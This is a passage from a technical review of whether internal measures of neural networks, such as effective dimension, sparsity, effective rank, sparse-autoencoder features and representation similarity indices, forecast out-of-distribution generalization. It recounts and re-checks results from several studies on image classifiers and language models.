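To find out which markers work, Chou and colleagues trained networks from five architecture families on CIFAR-10. They trained up to 48 networks for each combination of architecture and optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

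The OOD score in these experiments is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on new classes from CIFAR-100 or, in two cases, ImageNet. The score doesn't measure whether the network's own answers remain correct in a new setting. The probe also needs labelled examples of the new classes, although the marker does not.

A poster by Chou and colleagues gives the Pearson correlation between each of 18 markers and this score in 16 settings, each a combination of architecture, optimizer and new dataset. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The table shows the range of correlations for eight of the markers.

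| Marker, measured on ID test images | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Distance between images of the same class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| NC1 (higher means less collapse) | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Training accuracy | −0.56 | 0.73 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |

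The participation ratio is a simpler count of dimensions. It equals $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal direction. The ratio is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and near 1 if a single direction dominates. Chou and colleagues compute it for each class and average the results.

In all 16 settings, networks with looser class clusters did better on new classes, the opposite of what the original idea would predict. Effective dimension and utility were the most consistent markers, but in some settings another measure did better. For VGG-19, an older image classifier, trained with one of the two optimizers, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with the OOD score. Reversing the ranking would have worked well there, but as with COTT on Waterbirds, a developer would not have known to do so.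 Test accuracy correlated negatively with the OOD score in nine settings and positively in seven, while the sign for effective dimension never changed.

Weight decay and learning rate may confound this result, since they vary within every setting and are not among the 18 markers. Even if the marker only tracks these hyperparameters, it could still be useful to a developer who is comparing networks that someone else trained and may not know their values. It would then be less useful for choosing between copies that differ only in their random seed, like the 100 copies of BERT.

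High-dimensional classes also don't always indicate good generalization. Networks with random weights have very high-dimensional classes but generalize badly, so Chou and colleagues restrict their claim to trained networks with comparable ID accuracy.

The marker did not carry over to corrupted images. Chou and colleagues could score each network's own answers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without a probe. ID test accuracy was the best predictor, although it did not work in every case, and the geometric measures behaved differently from one corruption to another. Choosing a marker therefore requires knowing what kind of shift to expect. For the cow classifier, effective dimension might help predict how well its activations would separate goats from sheep, but ID accuracy would better predict its accuracy on blurred cows. Neither experiment tested a change of background, such as a cow on a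 beach.

### Recounting the ImageNet result

Chou and colleagues then tried the marker on networks that other people had trained. They took 20 architectures from PyTorch, each with two sets of weights, v1 and v2. The v2 weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy. They chose one set over the other only if both its effective dimension and its utility were higher by more than the estimated error, and otherwise made no choice. They compared these choices with the accuracy of linear probes on nine datasets covering flowers, cars, food, pets, wildlife, scenes, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

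They report that the marker was right 73.02% of the time, compared with 37.22% for ID accuracy. The first figure is 92 of 126 comparisons, which cover 14 architectures on nine datasets. They count 15 architectures with a verdict in the text but show only 14 in the table. The poster includes the missing one, a ResNeXt, on which the marker was right five times out of nine.

The second figure appears to cover a different set of comparisons, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. No whole number out of 126 gives 37.22%, but 67 out of 180 does, and 180 is the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures. The table below scores three rules on the same comparisons and counts one tie as a miss for every rule.

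| Rule for choosing the weights | 14 architectures in the paper | 15 architectures on the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 92 of 126 (73%) | 97 of 135 (72%) |
| Always choose v1 | 85 of 126 (67%) | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| Choose the higher ID accuracy | 40 of 126 (32%) | 44 of 135 (33%) |

ID accuracy does even worse by this measure, but it is a weak baseline because it always selects v2, and v1 usually transferred better. A rule that always selects v1, without inspecting the networks' internals, does nearly as well as the marker. The marker disagrees with that rule on only one architecture, a Wide ResNet, where it chose v2 and was right on eight of nine datasets, which accounts for its entire advantage of seven comparisons. Those nine results are not independent, since they all depend on the same two networks.

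The marker may be somewhat informative even on the architectures where it was inconclusive. If the 37.22% does cover all 20 architectures, v2 won 23 of the 45 comparisons on the five inconclusive ones. The v1 weights won 71% of the comparisons when the marker favoured them, so their advantage seems to disappear when the marker is inconclusive. A useful marker would produce this pattern, but with five inconclusive architectures it could easily be chance.

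The two largest vision transformers (image classifiers with the architecture that language models use) account for 13 of the marker's 34 misses. Both versions of these models start from a network trained on a much larger collection of photographs than ImageNet. The v1 weights keep that network frozen and add a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, while the v2 weights come from retraining the whole network on ImageNet. The two versions are therefore not an older and a newer recipe for training on ImageNet, and a marker that treats ImageNet as the v1 network's training data could go wrong.

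The results also vary by dataset. The marker was right for all 14 architectures on food but for only four on pets, where ID accuracy was right for 11. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so pets are hardly new classes for these networks. As with the corrupted images, ID accuracy did better than the marker where the new task was close to the old one.

Effective dimension and utility are not clearly better than simpler measures here. Chou and colleagues tried other markers and pairs of markers, including NC1 and the participation ratio, with accuracies from 62% to 76%. They do not claim to have found the best one. The choice between v1 and v2 also matters less to a developer who can retrain the whole network. When Chou and colleagues retrained it on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, though v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

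### Does a study of 52 networks contradict this?

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports that networks that compress more are more accurate. Yadav means something different by compression than Chou and colleagues do, so this result does not directly contradict their seemingly opposite finding.

Yadav took 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families and computed the participation ratio of each layer's activations for a sample of 2,000 images. Unlike Chou and colleagues, Yadav pooled the images of all classes. If $d_1$ is the result at the first layer and $d_L$ at the last, total compression is

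$$\mathcal{C} = \log\frac{d_L}{d_1}$$

A negative $\mathcal{C}$ means that the network reduces the number of dimensions across its layers. Across the 52 networks, $\mathcal{C}$ correlated with ImageNet accuracy at −0.65, so networks that compressed more did better. But the number of dimensions at the last layer correlated positively with accuracy, at 0.50. Controlling for the number of parameters strengthened both correlations, to −0.71 and 0.67.

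Both can be true because $\mathcal{C}$ also depends on the first layer. A network that goes from 100 dimensions to 20 has $\mathcal{C} = -1.6$, and one that goes from 30 to 10 has $\mathcal{C} = -1.1$. The first network compresses more but ends with twice as many dimensions. Chou and colleagues looked only at the penultimate layer. Both studies associate more dimensions near the output with better results.

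That agreement is weaker than it looks, because pooling the classes changes what the participation ratio measures. Suppose a network has collapsed completely, so that each of its $C$ classes is a single point and the points are equally far apart. The pooled activations still vary equally in $C - 1$ directions, so their participation ratio is $C - 1$, which for ImageNet would be 999. A network could therefore have a high pooled dimension even though its classes have completely collapsed.

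This may also explain a reversal in Yadav's own results. Among eight language models fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative, those with fewer dimensions tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.96). Full collapse gives a pooled dimension of 1 with two classes, and the best of these models had 1.27 and the worst 4.43. Among 11 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where full collapse gives 9, the best had 4.2 and the worst 1.9. In both cases the better model was closer to the full-collapse value, $C - 1$, from above with two classes and from below with ten. Yadav does not test this explanation. If it is right, the pooled dimension mostly reflects how cleanly a network separates its training classes.

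Yadav also argues that the relationship is causal, based on two interventions on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the activations raised their dimension and lowered accuracy, but noise would lower accuracy whether or not dimension mattered. Keeping only the 14 to 16 directions with the most variance lowered the dimension and changed accuracy by an average of just 0.03 points, which shows that the networks can recognize their training classes without the other directions. Those directions might still help a probe recognize new classes, as Chou and colleagues' results would suggest, but Yadav measured accuracy only on CIFAR-10.

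In an experiment on 15 larger language models, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between the models' compression and their dimension at the last layer. Yadav uses that dimension, rather than accuracy, as a sign of quality. Since compression is calculated from the same dimension, some correlation is almost guaranteed.

The two studies therefore don't conflict, but Yadav's adds little evidence about OOD performance. Yadav reports similar correlations for the ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, but doesn't explain in the main text how networks with 1,000 ImageNet outputs were scored on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The networks' ImageNet accuracy also ranges from 58% to 86%, and Yadav controls for their size but not for this difference. A marker could produce these correlations just by separating weak networks from strong ones, which ImageNet accuracy already does.

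## Do sparsity and effective rank forecast generalization?

Sparsity and effective rank apply to almost any network, including language models that predict the next word, which lack the small set of classes that measures of class clusters need. They describe how concentrated a network's activity or weights are in a few neurons or directions. Neither has reliably predicted OOD performance. In the largest experiment on effective rank, a correlation of 0.83 nearly disappears after controlling for how the models were trained.

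### Measuring concentration

A layer's activations are sparse if only a few neurons carry most of the activity for a given input. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures sparsity by squaring each activation and computing the share of the total that comes from the largest 10%. If one neuron in a layer of ten has an activation of 3 and the rest have 1, that share is 9/18, or 50%. If all ten activations are equal, the share is 10%.

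Class selectivity measures whether a single neuron responds mainly to one class. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. The selectivity index is

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

A neuron that averages 0.9 on cows and 0.1 on other animals has a selectivity index of 0.8. A sparse neuron isn't necessarily selective, since it could respond to a few images from every class.

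Effective rank applies to a matrix, which can hold either weights or the activations for a set of inputs. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_k$ show how strongly it uses each of its independent directions. Dividing each by their sum gives proportions $p_k$, and effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathcal{R} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

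If a matrix has four singular values, all equal to 1, its effective rank is 4. If they are instead 7, 1, 1 and 1, the proportions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and the effective rank is about 2.6. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. The participation ratio uses squared singular values, which gives the dominant direction more weight, so the second matrix has a participation ratio of only about 1.1.

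### Networks that memorize

A network can reach perfect training accuracy by memorizing every image's label. It should then use more of its capacity than a network that has found a general rule, so losing a random neuron should reduce its accuracy more. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by shuffling some of the training labels, which forces a network to memorize. They then set its neurons to zero one by one in random order and recorded how quickly training accuracy fell. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy sooner.

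They found the same pattern with correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in random seed and learning rate, the five that generalized best lost less accuracy when neurons were removed than the five that generalized worst. In another experiment, they trained two networks for each of 96 hyperparameter settings. The area under the accuracy curve had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they drew 48 settings at random and used this area to select one, the selection was among the best five 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. The selected model was on average one percentage point less accurate than the best.

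These results are strong, but they concern ordinary test accuracy, which a developer can measure directly on held-out data. Morcos and colleagues left OOD data to future work. The 96 settings also differed in learning rate and batch size, which could affect both the marker and the accuracy.

They also found that removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. In the CIFAR-10 networks it tended to do less (correlation −0.43), mainly because of the early layers. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, made networks less selective and less dependent on individual neurons, which suggested that selectivity might be harmful.

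### Making networks more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$ is the network's average selectivity, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalizes it. Penalizing selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by over two points. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every case.

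Their follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), measured accuracy on corrupted images, with 20 random seeds per setting for the two smaller architectures. The ResNet-18 scored 13.5% with ordinary training and 17% with the best penalty on selectivity. The penalty improved accuracy on all 15 corruption types for this network and on 14 of 19 for the CIFAR-10 network.

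Part of the ResNet-18's gain could come from its higher accuracy on clean images. Leavitt and Morcos therefore divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and the gain remained. This control is rough because the ratio can itself rise with clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks provide better evidence, since lower selectivity made them more robust to corruption without making them more accurate on clean images.

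By contrast, more selective networks were more robust to adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to fool a particular network. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The value of selectivity as a marker, like that of effective dimension, therefore depends on the kind of shift. For a change of classes, Chou and colleagues found that sparsity was a far weaker marker than their geometric measures.

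These experiments show that changing selectivity changes robustness, but not that selectivity can rank networks trained in the ordinary way, where it may vary less and many other things vary too. There is some indirect support for using it this way, because networks that were robust for other reasons also differed in selectivity in the expected direction. Training on blends of distorted images lowered selectivity, and training on adversarial images raised it.

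### Sparser inputs and sparser models

In language models, sparsity seems to depend on the input. Jin and colleagues found that the last layer's activations become sparser on harder maths problems, on longer documents, and when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. The pattern is noisy for individual inputs but clear in averages. The correlation between sparsity and difficulty was above 0.89 across the five difficulty levels of a set of 500 maths problems.

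Jin and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on artificial facts linked by logical rules. Their results suggest that a model with sparser activations than another isn't necessarily handling less familiar inputs and won't necessarily do worse. The table compares their smallest and largest models after 2,500 training steps. Energy is the share of squared activation in the top 5% of neurons.

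| Model | Energy, ID | Energy, OOD | Accuracy, ID | Accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion parameters | 26.0% | 26.3% | 42% | 31% |
| 1.34 billion parameters | 29.8% | 30.1% | 63% | 38% |

The larger model is both sparser and more accurate on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The two models differ in sparsity about ten times as much as either one differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a comparison of sparsity between models would mostly reflect something other than how familiar the inputs are.

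Sparsity also rises and then falls during training. In the largest model, the top 5% of neurons held about 27.5% of the energy before training, 31.8% after 1,300 steps and 27.8% after 5,000. The model therefore had almost the same sparsity before and after training, although its accuracy rose from near 10% to about 75%.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so sparsity across neurons may be less informative than sparsity across the concepts a model represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. If the features match real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn shortcuts.

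In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters, using about 4,000 prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

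A sparse probe generalized less well than an ordinary linear probe, which scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on OOD prompts. With around 20 SAE features, the sparse probe fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on familiar test prompts, but it was clearly worse on OOD prompts. With only one feature, it could not fit the training data.

The SAE also seems to discard information that matters mainly off-distribution. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, performance fell by about 0.002 on in-distribution test prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on off-distribution prompts. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

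SAEs did help the team find a shortcut in the data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. The team removed differences like this before running the comparison, and removing them helped the linear probe too.

Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the results, argued that they don't show that SAEs describe activations badly. Even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize better, since harmful intent may not depend on just a few concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people inspect the features and exclude those that look like shortcuts. For the cow classifier, they would remove a grass feature by hand instead of hoping that a sparse probe ignores it.

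Results elsewhere are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also found that ordinary probes generalized better than SAE probes under distribution shift. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best features reached about 80% accuracy on familiar data, compared with 90% for linear probes. Their OOD accuracy varied widely, though a few matched the linear probes on one dataset. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features had higher OOD accuracy than those built on the original activations. It suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet beforehand may have made the classes easier to learn.

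*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of familiar concepts, such as when a model has seen concepts 1 and 3 each with concept 2, but never with each other. Both linear probes and SAEs can fail on the new combination if the activations have fewer dimensions than there are concepts. In a toy example, an older method called sparse coding, which solves for the active concepts separately for each input, recovered them correctly.

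All of these studies compare classifiers built on a model's activations, not the models themselves. Comparing two models by the sparsity of their features would be difficult because that sparsity depends on how many features researchers give the SAE and how strongly they penalize active ones. The SAE's features also may not match the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features, and three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. SAEs may be more useful for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, and researchers found a "toxic persona" feature this way.

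### Effective rank in 108 language models

A language model's unembedding matrix turns the last layer's output vector into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. A matrix with low effective rank uses few directions, so it can produce fewer distinct patterns of scores, which seemed likely to hurt performance. Small Pythia models do get worse late in training while the effective rank of this matrix falls, and earlier researchers thought the low rank was the cause.

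Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 models from scratch on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings. Each size had 18 variants, which differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate, how far the learning rate fell during training, or amount of data. The list of variants includes the same baseline setting five times, so the 108 models cover only 84 distinct settings.

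The OOD data was code in many programming languages. The Pile also contains code, so the shift is fairly mild. The table shows how the effective rank of two matrices relates to OOD loss (lower is better).

| Relation to OOD loss | Unembedding matrix | Final-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | −0.67 | 0.83 |
| After a linear control for model size and data | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| After a scaling-law control for model size and data | −0.69 | 0.80 |
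| Partial correlation, controlling for all hyperparameters | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Change in explained variance | −0.004 | −0.009 |

In the raw correlations across the same 108 models, better models tended to have a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix but a lower one in the final-layer activations, so a higher rank does not consistently indicate a better model.

After controlling for the training hyperparameters, the correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.12, which is not statistically significant, so most of the original correlation comes from the training setup. Model size is again a likely confound.

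The last row is a test of prediction. Kulkarni and colleagues predicted OOD loss from model size, computing power and amount of data, then added effective rank and checked whether the predictions improved on models left out of the fit. The predictions got slightly worse, which can happen when an uninformative variable adds noise. Isotropy, which describes how evenly the unembedding vectors spread over different directions, helped the most of the five measures they tried, but it added only two percentage points of explained variance.

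The scaling-law control appears to contradict the other controls. Subtracting the loss that a standard formula predicts from a model's size and data leaves the correlations almost unchanged, which Kulkarni and colleagues take to mean that effective rank captures something beyond size and data. But a linear control for the same two variables removes the correlation entirely, so the formula may have fitted these models poorly.

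### Why ID loss predicts better

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that ID loss predicts OOD loss better than effective rank does, based on a plot in which the models lie close to a straight line, much like accuracy on the line. The table does not control for ID loss, so the partial correlation of 0.12 does not measure what effective rank adds for a developer who already knows ID loss.

In their ID results, the effective rank of the unembedding matrix ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum among the 28-million-parameter models with an ID loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the smallest models with an ID loss around 6.5. Since OOD loss followed ID loss closely, these large differences in rank probably had little effect on OOD loss.

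Effective rank mostly reflects how the models were trained. As batch size increased, the rank of the unembedding matrix rose steadily, but loss first improved and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, though the smallest models did best with weak weight decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both the rank and the loss. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix uses its directions, not whether those directions are useful, so a random matrix can score highly. ID loss measures prediction directly, and whatever improves prediction on ordinary text will often improve it on code.

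Low rank alone did not explain the decline of the Pythia models either. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia model except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained on less data with smaller batches, had a much lower rank but still did not decline late in training.

Effective rank was more informative about quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Some of the smallest models had good ID loss but very low rank, and they deteriorated badly after quantization. For these models, rank was a better warning sign than ID loss. The pattern was less consistent in larger models.

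When Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Python code and on mathematical web pages, ID loss before fine-tuning again did not reliably predict loss afterwards. Adding the effective rank of the final-layer activations as a predictor raised the explained variance by seven percentage points for Python and three for mathematics. These gains are small, but they suggest that a marker is more useful when ID performance is a weaker predictor.

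For the same reason, the code experiment provides little evidence about models like the 100 copies of BERT. As with torsion, a harder test would compare models that differ only in random seed.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to larger models. Gemma 2, the model in the DeepMind experiments, has over a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model Kulkarni and colleagues trained. Across their six model sizes, the partial correlation between the unembedding matrix's rank and loss went from 0.02 for the smallest models to −0.48 for the largest. They mark only the last as significant, and warn that each figure is based on 18 models with four or five control variables. With that many controls, a correlation would normally have to reach about 0.53 in magnitude to be significant, so even −0.48 is too weak. They suggest that the small models more often had batches that were too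 large for them, which kept their rank high while their loss got worse. If so, effective rank might be more closely related to performance in large, well-tuned models, but they did not train any large enough to test this.

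## Do similarity indices tell which model will fail?

A similarity index compares two models, whereas class geometry, sparsity and effective rank describe one model at a time. Researchers run the same inputs through both models, record the activations at a layer of each, and compute how alike the two representations are. These indices predict OOD accuracy moderately well among the 100 copies of BERT, but each copy is compared with the one already known to be best.

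### Three indices

Let $A$ and $B$ be matrices of two models' activations on the same $n$ inputs, with one row per neuron and one column per input. Researchers usually subtract each neuron's mean, then scale each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1.

The most popular index is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Written as a distance, it is

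$$d_{\mathrm{CKA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^\top\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is small if the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both models.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If the correlations are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the simplest distance is one minus their average. The projection-weighted form (PWCCA) gives more weight to sums that account for more of the first model's activity:

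$$d_{\mathrm{PWCCA}}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i c_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, a_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum of the first model's neurons and $a_j$ is the activity of its $j$-th neuron.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating one cloud of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measuring what separates them after that:

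$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(A,B) = \min_{R}\lVert B-RA\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2-2\lVert AB^\top\rVert_*$$

The matrix $R$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. For scaled representations, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

CKA, Procrustes and plain CCA all ignore the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. CKA and Procrustes also ignore rotations of the activations and, after normalization, their overall size. Plain CCA ignores any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer could undo such a transformation by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues object that training depends on scale, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activations vary most. They also prove that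 an index with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, because it then gives every full-rank representation the same score.

### Same directions, different strengths

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, show how the indices differ in a simple case. Suppose the two representations vary along the same directions but to different degrees, so they share singular vectors but have different singular values, $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$. The distances become

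$$d_{\mathrm{CKA}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\mu_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^4\,\sum_i\mu_i^4}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{CCA}} = 0, \qquad d_{\mathrm{Proc}} = \sum_i(\lambda_i-\mu_i)^2$$

For example, take two cow classifiers whose activations vary along one direction with the background and along another with the animal's shape. The background direction has a singular value of 3 in both. The shape direction has a singular value of 1 in the first classifier and 0.1 in the second.

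The CCA distance is zero, with or without projection weights, because the shape activations of the two classifiers still correlate perfectly. The CKA distance is only 0.006 out of a possible 1. CKA depends on fourth powers of the singular values, so in the first classifier the background direction counts 81 times as much as the shape direction. The Procrustes distance, after scaling, is 0.083 out of a possible 2, which is about seven times the CKA distance relative to their ranges. All of these distances would be the same if the two classifiers were swapped.

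### Deleting directions from BERT

Ding and colleagues checked this behaviour on the 768-neuron last layer of BERT. They deleted the layer's principal components (its independent directions of variation), starting with the weakest, and trained a linear probe on the remaining components to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probe scored 80% on the full representation, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original representation exceeded the average distance between BERTs pretrained with different random seeds.

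| Index | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore detects a change only when about 23 of the 768 directions are left, and by then most of the information the probe could use is gone.

PWCCA did best here, but it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues at first treated this as a fault because they assumed that models differing only in seed are essentially the same. The HANS results contradict that assumption, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed could reflect real differences in behaviour. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances with measured accuracy.

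### Distance and OOD accuracy

From a population of models, they take the one with the highest OOD accuracy as the reference. For every model, they use only ID inputs to compute the distance between its representation and the reference's. They also compute the gap between the two models' OOD accuracies. A high rank correlation between distance and gap means that models with representations closer to the reference's tend to have OOD accuracy closer to its own.

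The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over layers. The first row uses the 100 copies of BERT from McCoy and colleagues. The next two rows use 100 smaller BERTs that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned, with ten fine-tuning seeds for each of ten pretraining seeds. The last row covers 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers and 19 types of corruption.

| OOD test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
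| HANS, lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computable |

Because the reference is the best model, ordering the others by their accuracy gap from it is the same as ordering them by OOD accuracy, so Kendall's $\tau$ can be converted into pairwise accuracy. Ranking models by closeness to the reference puts 66% to 71% of pairs in the right order on HANS, 58% or 59% on antonyms, 51% to 54% on numerical reasoning and 52% on corrupted images. These figures are too high by up to about a percentage point, because the procedure counts the reference as one of the 100 models, at a distance of zero from itself.

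The HANS result is still impressive. ID accuracy barely varies among the 100 models, so it can't explain much of the correlation. Activations on familiar MNLI sentences alone carried information about how the models would behave on HANS.

The correlation depends on the layer, though, especially for CKA, where it was 0.66 at the seventh layer and 0.19 at the twelfth. A developer without HANS labels would not know to use the seventh. PWCCA's correlation varied less, from 0.41 to 0.65.

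Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker results elsewhere: OOD accuracy varied less in those populations than on HANS, and different pretraining seeds may make models differ in many ways unrelated to the test. The copies of BERT in the first row all began from the same pretrained weights, so a larger share of the distance between them may relate to the task. For the image classifiers, even the sign of the Procrustes correlation varied. It was 0.17 for one kind of noise and −0.23 for changes in contrast.

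### Distance is not quality

A similarity index measures how far apart two models are, so without other information it can't show which one will fail. CKA and Procrustes distances are symmetric, so the distance from $f$ to $g$ equals the distance from $g$ to $f$. PWCCA can change when the models are swapped, because its weights come from the first one, but neither of the two values indicates which model is better.

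Choosing a reference model $r$ solves this problem, because each model's distance from $r$ then gives a marker, $m(f) = -d(f, r)$, which is higher for models closer to $r$. But the marker's usefulness depends on the choice of $r$, and Ding and colleagues found theirs by scoring all 100 models on HANS with labels. A developer who had those scores could deploy the best model without the marker. Their experiment shows that representations contain information about OOD behaviour, but not how to extract it from ID data alone.

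A mediocre reference would be much less useful, because a model scoring 5% on HANS and one scoring 55% could be equally far from a reference scoring 30%. Ding and colleagues add that a poor model may be far from the good ones but even further from other poor ones that make different mistakes. The model closest to all the others would also be a risky reference. Most of the 100 copies followed the wrong rule on HANS, so the most typical copy probably did too.

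The method makes more sense when a developer already trusts a model, perhaps because it has worked well in the new setting for years, and must choose between two retrained replacements. Even then, judging by the HANS figures, the developer would choose correctly about 70% of the time in a favourable case, where every model started from the same pretrained weights. A replacement with a different architecture would be harder to judge. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that similarity indices can be used to distinguish model families, and that stricter indices separate them more clearly. The distance between an old model and a new one from another family might therefore reflect their architectures more than their behaviour.

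A very close match to a trusted model's representations is more informative than a large difference from them, because a model with different representations may perform just as well. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), models whose representations were nearly identical by the paper's own measure almost always had similar accuracy, but models with dissimilar representations often had similar accuracy too.

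### Scores that move while accuracy stays put

A reference would help less if the distance itself could change for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that this can happen with CKA. Take a centred set of activations and a copy of it. Split the inputs into two groups, the smaller containing a share $q$ of them, and move one group in the copy further and further away in a single direction. The CKA similarity between the original and the copy approaches

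$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the smaller group's mean activation in the original, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of an activation vector, and $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio. If the smaller group is a single image out of 10,000, the first factor is about 1/10,000, so one outlier can bring the similarity close to zero.

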